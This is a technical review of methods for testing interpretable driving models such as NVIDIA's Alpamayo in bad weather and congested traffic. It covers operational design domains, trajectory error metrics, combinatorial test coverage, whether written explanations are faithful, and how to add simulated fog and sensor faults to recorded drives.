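# Testing interpretable driving models in congested city traffic and bad weather

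## Interpretable driving models and the conditions they must handle

An interpretable driving model is software that plans how a car should move and gives people a readable account of its decisions. The account can be a written sentence, a map marking where the car should avoid driving, or a list of detected objects. Engineers use these accounts to find faults, and developers offer them to safety assessors as evidence. Both the driving and the account may be reliable on a clear day but fail in fog or a traffic jam. Tests therefore need to vary the weather, light, road layout and traffic density.

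### From sensors to a planned path

The conventional self-driving system is modular. A perception program finds vehicles, people, lanes and signals in the camera images and laser scans. A prediction program estimates where the other road users will go. A planning program chooses a trajectory, the car's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a series of points. A control program turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked can inspect the results passed between the programs.

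*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, grants the modular design this advantage but also lists its drawbacks. Developers tune each module for its own goal, such as detection accuracy, rather than for safe and comfortable driving. Errors also compound from one module to the next. If the perception program misses a pedestrian in heavy rain, every later program runs as if the pedestrian were not there.

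An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one jointly trained system that maps raw sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and acceleration. The idea dates to 1988, when a small neural network named ALVINN steered using a camera and a laser range finder. Many current models learn by imitation. Developers record human drivers and train the network to reproduce their actions. Chen and colleagues describe a weakness of this method called causal confusion, in which the network learns a false correlation between input and action. For example, it might learn to keep braking because the car has just been braking, and ignore the red light that made the human driver stop. An observer could not distinguish this from braking for the light until conditions changed.

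### Four kinds of readable account

Designers can make an end-to-end driving model more interpretable by having it produce intermediate results. Some models output detected objects or a map of the lanes. Others output a cost map, in which the network assigns a cost to each spot in a bird's-eye view of the scene. A sampler then proposes many trajectories, and the software picks the one with the lowest total cost. During training, developers lower the cost of the human driver's path and raise the cost of the alternatives. An engineer who sees high costs around a cyclist can tell why the path bends there. Because the software uses the map to choose the path, the map is better evidence of the reason for that choice than a picture drawn afterwards. However, it doesn't show why the network assigned a high cost to that spot.

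An attention map shows how much weight the network gave to each region of the input image, and a saliency map shows which pixels affect the output most. A typical map has a bright patch over the brake lights of the car ahead. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, class both as after-the-fact methods that approximate a model's reasoning without exposing it. The maps also show which parts of the image mattered, but not what the network detected there. On a wet road at night, a bright patch on the asphalt could mean that the network detected a lane marking or that it mistook a reflection for one.

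Named concepts are quantities that people already have words for. Chen and colleagues cite models that first predict the state of the traffic light, the car's offset from the lane centre and the distance to the vehicle in front, and then drive from those values. A tester can check whether each value is correct. However, a human-made list leaves things out. If it has no entry for a wet road, the part of the model that drives cannot respond to one.

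The newest kind is written reasoning, which vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce along with a trajectory from camera images and text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj quote a typical output: "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane." Such reasoning is appealing because anyone can read it, but that is also the reason to be careful with it.

### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

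The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a family of VLAs named Alpamayo, whose weights outside researchers can download and test. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first model under that name. NVIDIA renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and now lists it as Alpamayo 1 Nano, according to *LLM Info* (2026), the company's reference page on the family. This model and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each have about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

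NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the successor's model card, describes the architecture. By default, the model receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, along with the car's recent motion and any text commands. The backbone, a vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters, processes these inputs and writes a "chain of causation", usually a single sentence giving a driving decision and its cause. The action expert, a smaller network with 2.3 billion parameters, then produces a trajectory of 64 points spaced 0.1 seconds apart, covering 6.4 seconds of driving.

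The action expert starts with random noise and refines it, in ten steps by default, into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. A simple equation of motion called the unicycle model then converts those pairs into positions and headings. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model uses these control values instead of generating the points directly because training on raw positions proved sensitive to sensor noise, and the control values led to better driving.

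Interpretability depends most on what information the action expert receives. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the action expert attends at every layer to the backbone's stored results for the whole sequence, which includes the images, motion history, prompt and generated sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but information from the images also reaches the action expert without passing through the sentence, and nothing in the architecture forces the path to follow the sentence.

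To label NVIDIA's training data, annotators watch the two seconds of video before a driving decision and note the factors that could matter. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the decision from a closed list, and write a sentence that cites only the factors they noted. This keeps them from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. People check about a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure. In an evaluation on 2,000 samples, the labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form ones. Still, each label is an observer's judgement of why a human driver acted. A model that learns to write such sentences has learned what a good explanation looks like, but its explanations may not describe its own computation.

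*Alpamayo-R1* also describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good reasoning, a good trajectory and agreement between the two. A tester should check which weights have been through this stage. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, report that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only supervised training, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. If so, the downloadable Alpamayo-R1 may lack the gains that its paper credits to reinforcement learning.

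Two larger changes came later in 2026. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), a model card from August, describes a model for data centres with a 32-billion-parameter backbone. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has a 2-billion-parameter backbone and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from image to trajectory on a computer built for cars. To save time, it generates reasoning only when needed, so a tester can't count on an explanation for every moment of a drive and would want to know whether explanations appear more or less often in bad weather.

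Manalu and colleagues also describe two VLAs that connect text and path differently. AutoVLA has no separate action expert. Its backbone writes structured reasoning in several steps, then continues the same sequence with action tokens drawn from a fixed codebook of short physical movements, so every action token can depend directly on the text before it. ORION condenses its camera history, uses a language model to answer several rounds of questions about the scene, and passes its planner the internal representation of one special planning token, but not the emitted text. Of the three designs, ORION's gives the least reason to assume that editing the text would change the car's path, though only a test can settle this for any of them.

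### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a person, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the action. Suppose a car slows down while its model writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. Manalu and colleagues point out that such a sentence implies both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Both claims can be false even when the explanation sounds right. The model may have slowed because it was approaching a junction, where the drivers in its training data usually slow down, and the pedestrian happened to be there.

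Evaluators commonly score vision-language-action models (VLAs) by comparing the text with a reference text and the trajectory with a recorded one. A model can do well on both even if its text and trajectory are unconnected. Testing the connection requires an intervention, such as changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

Faithfulness in good conditions does not guarantee faithfulness in bad ones. Priyadershi and Frtunikj worry about a case in which morning fog degrades the camera feed, the model loses track of the vehicle ahead, and its explanation changes to keeping the lane because the road is clear. That explanation may be faithful to what the model computed, but it is false about the road. A tester therefore has to check separately whether an explanation matches the computation and whether it matches the scene.

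### Conditions a model was built for, and conditions it meets

Developers are supposed to state the limits of every automated driving system as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, light and traffic in which the system is designed to drive. An ODD might cover city streets up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in light rain but not in fog. Traffic belongs in it as much as weather does, because a developer may have the system switch off automatic lane changes when traffic is heavy.

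Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and the conditions it later runs in. Some benchmarks create this shift on purpose. In NoCrash, as Chen and colleagues describe it, developers train a model in one simulated town in certain kinds of weather, then test it in another town in different weather.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer commits to the system working, while the training distribution describes the conditions in the data. Fog can be inside the ODD but rare in the training recordings. This is the combination to look for first, because the developer has promised something that the model has had little chance to learn. If fog is outside the ODD, the system isn't expected to drive well in it, and the test is whether it detects the fog and brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped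 state.

Bad weather and congestion strain a driving model in different ways. Weather causes problems even on an empty road. Fog lowers contrast, drops on the lens blur the image, and low sun can wash out a traffic light. Water and ice also reduce grip, and at a given speed, halving the friction doubles the braking distance. Alpamayo's inputs contain no measurement of grip, and the unicycle model has no term for it. A trajectory that is physically feasible in that model may therefore require more braking than a wet road allows, unless the network has learned to recognise wet roads from the images.

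In congestion, the sensors may work well except where other vehicles block the view. The difficulty comes from other road users, who react to the car and to one another. Their interactions multiply, and there is little room for error. Often several actions are right, such as merging now or letting one more car pass. Congestion and bad weather also make each other worse, because rain calls for a longer gap to the vehicle in front, and in dense traffic another driver will move into that gap.

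The labelling scheme in *Alpamayo-R1* covers traffic more fully than weather. Its closed list of driving decisions has several entries for traffic, including following a lead vehicle, yielding, and searching for a gap before a merge, but none for slowing down because of rain or fog. The nearest entry, speed adaptation, covers road features such as curves and speed bumps. Weather and visibility are among the possible causes, but none of the 16 scene types used to select clips is defined by weather. Annotators are also instructed to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped vehicle, over background conditions. This rule is sensible, since earlier datasets were full of empty phrases like "sunny weather", but it may also teach the model to leave weather out of its explanations when weather was part of the reason. This is a guess based on the design, and a tester could check it.

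### Measuring a trajectory

An open-loop test uses recorded data, and the model's output does not affect what it sees next. The model receives the sensor data of a real drive and proposes a trajectory, and the evaluator compares it with the path the human driver took. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories:

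$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $p_t$ is the recorded one, and $T$ is the number of points.

Suppose a driver went straight ahead at 10 metres per second, so the recorded points after one, two and three seconds are (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). The first number is metres forward and the second is metres to the left. A model predicts (10, 0), (20, 1) and (33, 4). The distances between matching points are 0, 1 and 5 metres, and the ADE is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.0 metres.

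Another model might predict (8, 0), (18, 0) and (28, 0), with each point 2 metres behind the recorded one. Its ADE is also 2.0 metres, so ADE does not distinguish this car, which stays in its lane, from the other, which ends up 4 metres to the left, quite possibly in oncoming traffic.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured a mean ADE of 2.00 metres for Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 recorded scenes without added disturbance, compared with 6.32 metres for a baseline that continued straight at the current speed. NVIDIA prefers minADE, a less strict measure based only on whichever of several sampled trajectories (six in NVIDIA's figures) is closest to the recording. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the test set. For Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's model card gives 1.11 metres on 937 difficult samples, while the company's page on the Alpamayo family gives 0.916 metres, apparently on a different set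 of 1,434.

ADE can penalize a model for driving cautiously in bad weather. Testers often take a drive recorded in clear conditions and apply a perturbation, which is a controlled change to the sensor data, such as added fog. The recorded path still comes from a driver who could see clearly. A model that slows down for the fog, as it should, departs from that path and gets a worse score. Priyadershi and Frtunikj concede that part of a moderate rise in ADE could reflect appropriate caution.

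In a closed-loop test the model drives, and its actions change what it sees next. Most such tests run in a simulator, and many report a driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. Unlike tests on recordings, closed-loop tests show whether a small error dies out or grows. If a model drifts half a metre to the side, for example, it has to continue from there. They also accept any safe choice, whereas an open-loop test penalises a model for merging later when the recorded driver merged at once, even if both were fine. Chen and colleagues conclude that good open-loop results do not prove good closed-loop driving, and they recommend closed-loop tests wherever a realistic one is available. However, results from a simulator need not carry over to a real road, and the realism of simulated rain depends on how well it was modelled.

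### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If a car with a VLA crosses a foggy junction without incident and the model outputs "keep lane since the road ahead is clear", someone could cite the drive to support three different claims.

One claim is that the car drives well in fog. A single crossing is the right kind of evidence for this, but it is weak. Many more crossings with few collisions would make the evidence strong.

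Another claim is that the car adapts correctly to fog, slowing down and leaving more room according to how far it can see. A safe crossing doesn't establish this, because the car may have gone through at its clear-day speed and met nobody. To support the claim, a tester has to compare the car's behavior in the same scene with and without fog. A car can also overreact, braking hard for a haze that barely affects visibility.

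The last is that the explanation stays true in fog. Here, the example counts against the model if it failed to detect a vehicle ahead, even if the crossing went well. The reverse also happens when a model generates an accurate description of the fog, and even a statement that it is slowing down, but does not change its trajectory.

Published results often support one of these claims but are read as support for another. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a trajectory, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation. These figures measure only driving, and because they pool all conditions, they do not show that the model drives well in rain. The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats them next to an editing note, "TODO: update the number when have 10B model", which suggests that they come from an earlier, smaller model.

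The paper's 45% improvement in reasoning quality is based on assessments by another large model acting as critic, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. The 37% improvement in consistency means that text and trajectory agree more often. An explanation needs this agreement to be useful, but a model that plans a trajectory from the images and writes a matching sentence would score just as well as one whose reasoning determines the trajectory.

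## Choosing the conditions to test

Testers cannot check how well a car drives in every condition. Rain alone varies in intensity, and it can fall by day or by night, on a country lane or on a street full of buses. Testers have to choose a set of conditions small enough to test, and that choice limits what they can conclude from the results.

### What the developer has promised

The obvious starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), which records the conditions the developer has promised the system can handle. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a taxonomy for writing one, with three top-level groups: scenery elements such as road types and junctions, environmental conditions such as weather and light, and dynamic elements, meaning the other road users and the car itself. Developers have to state measurable limits. If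 a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can also depend on each other. In ISO's example, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain. To check this, a tester would have to vary speed and rain together.

Khastgir (2020) suggested finer classes in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British specification that informed the ISO standard. Rain is moderate from 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres an hour, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100. Snow is heavy when visibility is below 500 metres. Daylight means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. Traffic density and road user type are separate attributes. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) has since replaced the specification with guidance on applying the ISO standard. ASAM (2025), an industry standards association,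 has released OpenODD, a format that lets software read an ODD and its inclusion and exclusion rules.

These lists help testers remember which conditions to consider, but they don't show which ones make a particular model fail. Their classes also match weather reports and human eyesight more closely than they match what a camera records. A lamplit street usually has about ten lux, which puts it in the same class as dusk, although the two look very different in an image. Regulators haven't settled on a taxonomy either. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the adoption of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, but the UN's working group, the ADS IWG, still lists an ODD taxonomy among the items that the regulations left out.

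ISO calls for tests inside the operational design domain (ODD), across its boundary and outside it. A plan that stays inside the ODD never tests the move to a minimal risk condition. For a car limited to light rain, a boundary test could let the rain build from 2 to 4 millimetres an hour during a drive, and an outside test could check that the system does not start in a downpour.

### Counting the conditions

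Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, turned the open-ended list into a grid. They used five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: summer, winter, spring or fall
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

This gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. A k-factor test set contains the conditions that differ from the training condition in exactly k factors. Suppose a model learned to drive on rural roads in summer, in dry weather, by day, among cars. The scene can change in one way, the season in three, the weather in two, and the time and the road users in one each, so 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 conditions differ in one factor. The other counts come from multiplying out a polynomial with one bracket per factor, in which the 1 stands for leaving the factor alone and the term in $x$ for changing it:

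$$(1+x)(1+3x)(1+2x)(1+x)(1+x) = 1 + 8x + 24x^2 + 34x^3 + 23x^4 + 6x^5$$

The coefficient of $x^k$ is the number of conditions in the k-factor set. There are 24 conditions with two changes and 34 with three, before the tester removes impossible ones such as summer snow. Most conditions in the grid therefore differ from training in two or more factors, and a plan that varies one factor at a time never tests them.

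Mallak and Maalouf ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. For each condition they ran 100 episodes of 200 steps at 30 steps a second, so each episode lasted less than seven seconds. An episode succeeded if the car reached the end without colliding, leaving the road or failing in a similar way. The models are small networks that turn a camera image into steering and throttle. The models produce no explanations, so the study tests only their driving and doesn't show how reliable explanations would be in the same conditions.

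### Which changes hurt

Moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each lowered success by about 31 points on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10 points, and rain by about 7. The study did not include traffic density as a factor, so the 10-point drop does not measure the effect of congestion. The rain figure is hard to use because the paper calls the rain "moderate" in one place and "light" in another and gives no rate. These are different classes on Khastgir's scale, and neither covers heavy rain.

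The models behind these averages also differed widely. The best one lost 39 points in the city but only 8 at night. Its small driving network received features from BLIP-2, a large vision model already trained on general images. Mallak and Maalouf tested two more pretrained models, CLIP and DINO, in the same way, and compared all three with networks trained only on the driving recordings. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes by the number of changed factors. "Transformer" and "convolutional" are two common designs for image networks.

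| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | not given | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Transformer with DINO features | not given | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer, driving data only | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Convolutional network, driving data only | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Transformer with 16 frames, driving data only | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |

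Pretrained features helped a lot, which is encouraging for vision-language-action models (VLAs) because they also start from pretrained vision. But BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per image, and a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time. CLIP did almost as well and took roughly 70 milliseconds.

Reporting only drops can be misleading, as the row for 16 frames shows. That model failed in 39% of episodes in its training condition, so losing only half a point at the first change doesn't make it robust.

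The rise between two changes and three also deserves little weight. For the BLIP-2 model, the averages cover 5 of the 8 possible one-factor conditions, 7 of the 24 two-factor conditions and 3 of the 34 three-factor conditions. The one-factor group includes a dry city by day, where the model succeeded in only 60.6% of episodes, and no condition in the three-factor group was nearly as hard. A tester who reports an average for each k should list the conditions it covers.

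### What more data and more varied data bought

The 11.8-point gain that Mallak and Maalouf credit to more training data came from comparing five spring recordings with 14 summer ones. When both sets were recorded in summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Training on a single fall recording gave 51.5%, which was higher than the result from the five spring recordings. The content of the recordings evidently mattered at least as much as their number.

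More varied training data helped in some conditions. Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 model's training raised its success rate in the dry city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it by 1.7 points in the original condition. In a rainy city by day, the rate fell from 80.7% to 78.7%.

They also suggest training on snowy winter roads for robustness to single changes, because a model trained there succeeded in 98% of one-factor tests, against 65% for one trained in summer. The comparison isn't fair, because the conditions that differ by one factor are not the same for each training condition. In the paper's results table, only one condition is a single factor away from the snowy winter road, and it has the same road type and weather, with animals in place of cars. The 98% may well reflect one of the mildest changes in the study.

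### Do the effects add up?

If each factor did its damage independently, the drops would add up. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the drops from changing factors A and B alone, and $d_{AB}$ the drop from changing both. The interaction is

$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

A positive interaction means that two changes together lower performance by more than the sum of their separate drops. Mallak and Maalouf measured an average drop of 28.6 points for the move to a city at night. This is smaller than the drop for the city or the night alone, so the interaction is about −34 points. At the other extreme, going from spring to summer and from day to night at once lowered performance by 81 points.

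They conclude that season and time are especially harmful together. In their data, however, only a model trained in spring can be tested on a change from spring to summer, and the spring model was the weakest of the three they compared across training conditions. That weakness, rather than the combination of factors, probably accounts for some of the 81 points.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting in the city at night brings back edges that darkness hides. That may be true, but the BLIP-2 model also did better in the city in rain (80.7%) than in dry conditions (60.6%), and it's hard to see how rain would help. A more mundane explanation is that the recordings come from different streets and the dry daytime ones were harder to drive. Mallak and Maalouf used the same routes for every model, but they don't report using the same roads for every condition.

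### Keeping the road the same

A paired test removes this doubt by having the car drive a route twice, with one thing changed between the runs. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes, in CARLA, the simulator that most closed-loop research uses. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, but with a single unfamiliar element, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. To check that the altered routes were drivable, they ran a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's internal state. It succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes and 97.0% of the originals.

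Seven learned models did worse on the altered routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points, and the average relative fall was 22.8%. SimLingo, a driving model that can also describe its actions in words, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24 points and a relative fall of 31%.

The pairs also help locate the fault. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so its failures can't come from not detecting them, yet it had the largest relative drop of all. At one type of construction site, its score fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. The model had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around anything that blocks the lane.

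SimLingo shows why a tester should keep the text a model generates during such runs. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, it planned to slow down but still collided in 87% of cases, and its text often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

None of the 17 types of change in Fail2Drive involves weather or light, but a tester can apply its method to weather by driving the same route in the same traffic, once in clear air and once in fog. In some of Fail2Drive's pairs of routes, the right action changes along with the scene. For example, the original road may be open and the altered one blocked, so the car must stop and wait. A lower score can then reflect both the unfamiliar sight and the unfamiliar task. Fog creates the same problem, because a car should slow down in it.

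A pair also compares only two values. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, vary one measured quantity in small steps to find the point where the model's behaviour changes. In one series, the gap left by two parked cars narrows over 12 widths, from 3.64 metres to nothing, and the measured width determines whether the car should stop. SimLingo never stopped, and it hit the parked cars in all 12 runs at widths too narrow to pass. Its average on the usual driving score was still 52.2, higher than the 37.8 for the rule-based program, which stopped every time.

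The same approach would work for fog, with visibility reduced in steps from 200 metres to 20. The tester would need a rule for the right action at each step, for example that the car must be able to stop within the visible distance.

### Covering combinations with few tests

Single changes and pairs of runs leave most of the grid untouched. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reaches further by choosing a small set of tests in which every pair of factor levels occurs at least once. Engineers call such a set a covering array. It needs at least as many tests as there are combinations of the two largest factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two three-level and two two-level factors, where nine tests do the work of 36. In the driving grid the largest factors are season and weather,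 so the minimum is 4 × 3 = 12 tests, and 12 are enough:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | rural, day, cars | urban, night, animals | rural, night, cars |
| Fall | urban, day, animals | rural, night, animals | urban, day, cars |
| Winter | rural, night, animals | urban, day, cars | urban, day, animals |
| Spring | urban, night, cars | rural, day, cars | rural, night, animals |

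Any two levels, such as urban and night, appear together somewhere in the table, but some combinations of three do not. For example, the plan includes snow at night, snow in a city and cities at night, but no snowy night in a city.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a formula for this kind of gap. The t-way coverage of a data set $D$ is

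$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the data and $U^t$ the set of all valid ones. If every combination counts as valid, the 12 tests cover all 66 pairs but only 108 of the 164 triples, or 66%.

Some combinations of conditions are invalid. If snow falls only in winter, for example, three of the four snow tests have to be deleted. The remaining test has snow in a city by day, which leaves no test of snow at night or on a rural road. It's therefore better to exclude invalid combinations before generating the plan than to delete tests afterwards.

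*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards laboratory NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all involve six or fewer, so testing only pairs of conditions is not enough. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* cites a fatal crash that required a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. It also quotes a 2023 comparison on automated driving, in which tests covering every three-factor combination found all the types of fault under study, while random tests and automated searches missed some in some experiments.

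The rule about six factors comes mainly from conventional software, where a given combination either triggers a bug or doesn't. A driving network may get through a snowy junction nine times and fail the tenth. One pass shows little, so each test in the plan has to be a batch of runs. Coverage also doesn't measure variation within a level, so a plan that includes "rain" counts as complete whether the rate was 2 millimetres an hour or 40. When a test fails, several factors usually differ from training at once, so the tester still needs one-factor tests to find the cause. The training condition, its eight neighbours and the covering array total 20 distinct conditions out of 96, a manageable start.

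The same arithmetic can compare training data with the conditions a car meets in service. *Systematic Training and Testing* divides the number of combinations that occur in service but not in training by the total number that occur in service. A result of 0.1 would mean that a tenth of the combinations on the road were absent from the training data. An outside tester can rarely compute this, because it requires access to the training set and labels for every recording. The usefulness of combinatorial coverage for machine learning also depends heavily on the data set, according to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023).

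### Weighting by how often conditions occur

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, raises a more fundamental objection, that combinatorial selection ignores how common each condition is. The paper's example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, its true accuracy is 90.7%.

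The 12-test plan has the same problem, because a third of its tests take place in snow. In a city where it snows on 3% of days, a plain average over the plan would give snow about eleven times its proper weight.

Wiesbrock wants test cases to appear in proportion to their frequency in service. For estimating an overall success rate this is right, but a tester who followed it strictly would spend very few runs on snow or dense fog, where a driving model may be at its worst. It seems better to cover the rare combinations on purpose, report the success rate $s_c$ for each condition $c$, and weight the results afterwards by the share of driving $p_c$ that takes place in it:

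$$S = \sum_c p_c\, s_c$$

Each share must be for a whole combination of conditions. If rain and heavy traffic tend to coincide, multiplying their separate frequencies underestimates how often they occur together. In Wiesbrock's method, the tester specifies how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, and software calculates the frequencies of the combinations. This requires local weather and traffic records, and the shares for one city won't fit another.

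## Adding weather and sensor faults to recorded drives

The cheapest way to test a driving model in fog is to add fog to a recorded drive. A tester alters the sensor data, runs the model again and compares its outputs with and without the fog. The road and traffic stay the same, so this is a paired test like those in Fail2Drive, but it doesn't need a simulator or a car. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo 1 this way.

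### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the unaltered recordings and save its trajectories and text.
2. Run it on the same recordings again with a new random seed. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) sample their output, so two clean runs differ. A change in fog that is no larger than this difference means nothing.
3. Apply the perturbation to every image the model receives, including past frames.
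4. Run the model on the altered images, leaving the car's speed, the route command and the text prompt as they were.
5. Compare the outputs scene by scene.

*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) runs every clean scene twice, for the reason given in step 2. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ten families of driving VLA, alters the raw images before each model resizes them, so that all models get the same fog. AutoVLA takes four frames from each of three cameras, so this means altering 12 images per decision.

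Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboDriveVLM* that the usual scores leave out frames in which a language-based model fails to produce a valid trajectory. A model's average can then improve when it fails completely on the hardest frames. Fu and colleagues score such frames as zero, which seems right.

### How fog changes an image

Fog scatters light. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and some daylight that has nothing to do with the object gets scattered into the lens. The standard formula adds the two effects:

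$$I = J e^{-bd} + A\left(1 - e^{-bd}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, $J$ is the brightness it would record in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself, $d$ is the distance to the object in metres, and $b$ is the share of light lost per metre. Fog adds the same brightness to two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them is multiplied by $e^{-bd}$.

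Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so $b \approx 3/V$ for a visibility of $V$ metres. When visibility is 100 metres, $b$ is about 0.03 per metre. An object 50 metres away then keeps $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, of its contrast, and one 20 metres away keeps about 55%. Suppose a dark car 50 metres away has brightness 50, the road behind it 150 and the fog 200. In the foggy image, the car has brightness 167 and the road 189, so the difference between them falls from 100 to 22.

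The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which a camera doesn't measure. Guo and Song estimate it from the pixel's height in the image, as if everything lay flat on the ground. This works for the road surface, but the roof of a nearby truck appears as high in the image as the distant road, so the formula adds too much fog to the roof. The formula also assumes the fog is equally bright throughout the scene, which is wrong at night, when headlights light up the fog just in front of the car and halos form around street lamps.

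### Rain, snow, glare and the other sensors

Many cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. Bad weather affects the three sensors differently:

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Distant points vanish, and droplets near the car produce false ones | Almost no effect |
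| Rain | Streaks, drops on the lens, reflections on the road | Fewer points from the wet road, some false points | Shorter range in heavy rain |
| Snow | Flakes block the view, and snow covers lane markings | Many false points near the car | Wet snow on the sensor's cover can block it |
| Glare | Part of the image turns white | Usually little effect | No effect |

Radar works in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are much longer than the droplets are wide. But its picture is coarse, and a pedestrian may appear as a single point.

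A simple lidar simulation keeps each point with probability $e^{-ad}$, where $d$ is its distance and $a$ sets the severity. With $a = 0.03$, it keeps 74% of the points at 10 metres and 22% of those at 50 metres. The camera's value of $b$ can't simply be reused for $a$, because the laser pulse crosses the fog twice and its energy falls as $e^{-2bd}$. Whether the sensor still registers a point also depends on how reflective the surface is, so it may detect a licence plate but miss a dark tyre. A tester therefore has to set $a$ by comparing the simulated scans with real foggy ones, and add false points as well as delete true ones.

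Liao and colleagues delete points, distort the point cloud locally and insert outliers. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also uses faults unrelated to weather, such as missing laser beams and crosstalk between sensors. If a car has several sensors, the perturbations have to match, because adding fog to the camera images but not to the lidar scans simulates a dirty camera instead of foggy weather.

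Whole-image perturbations do not reproduce another common problem, glare or mud that hides only part of the view. Guo and Song model glare as a bright core with a wide bloom around it, and lens dirt as a dark, blurred disc covering between 8% and 60% of the image. They selected 691 scenes with a road user on the car's path, then placed the glare or dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image.

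The dirt's position mattered much more than how badly it degraded the image. Dirt away from the road user left the plans unchanged. When it covered the road user, AutoVLA and another VLA, Impromptu-VLA, kept their speed or sped up, and AutoVLA's plans led to more collisions. A third VLA, Qwen-Drive, slowed down. An average over randomly placed dirt would combine both placements and understate the hazard.

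### From detection scores to collision rates

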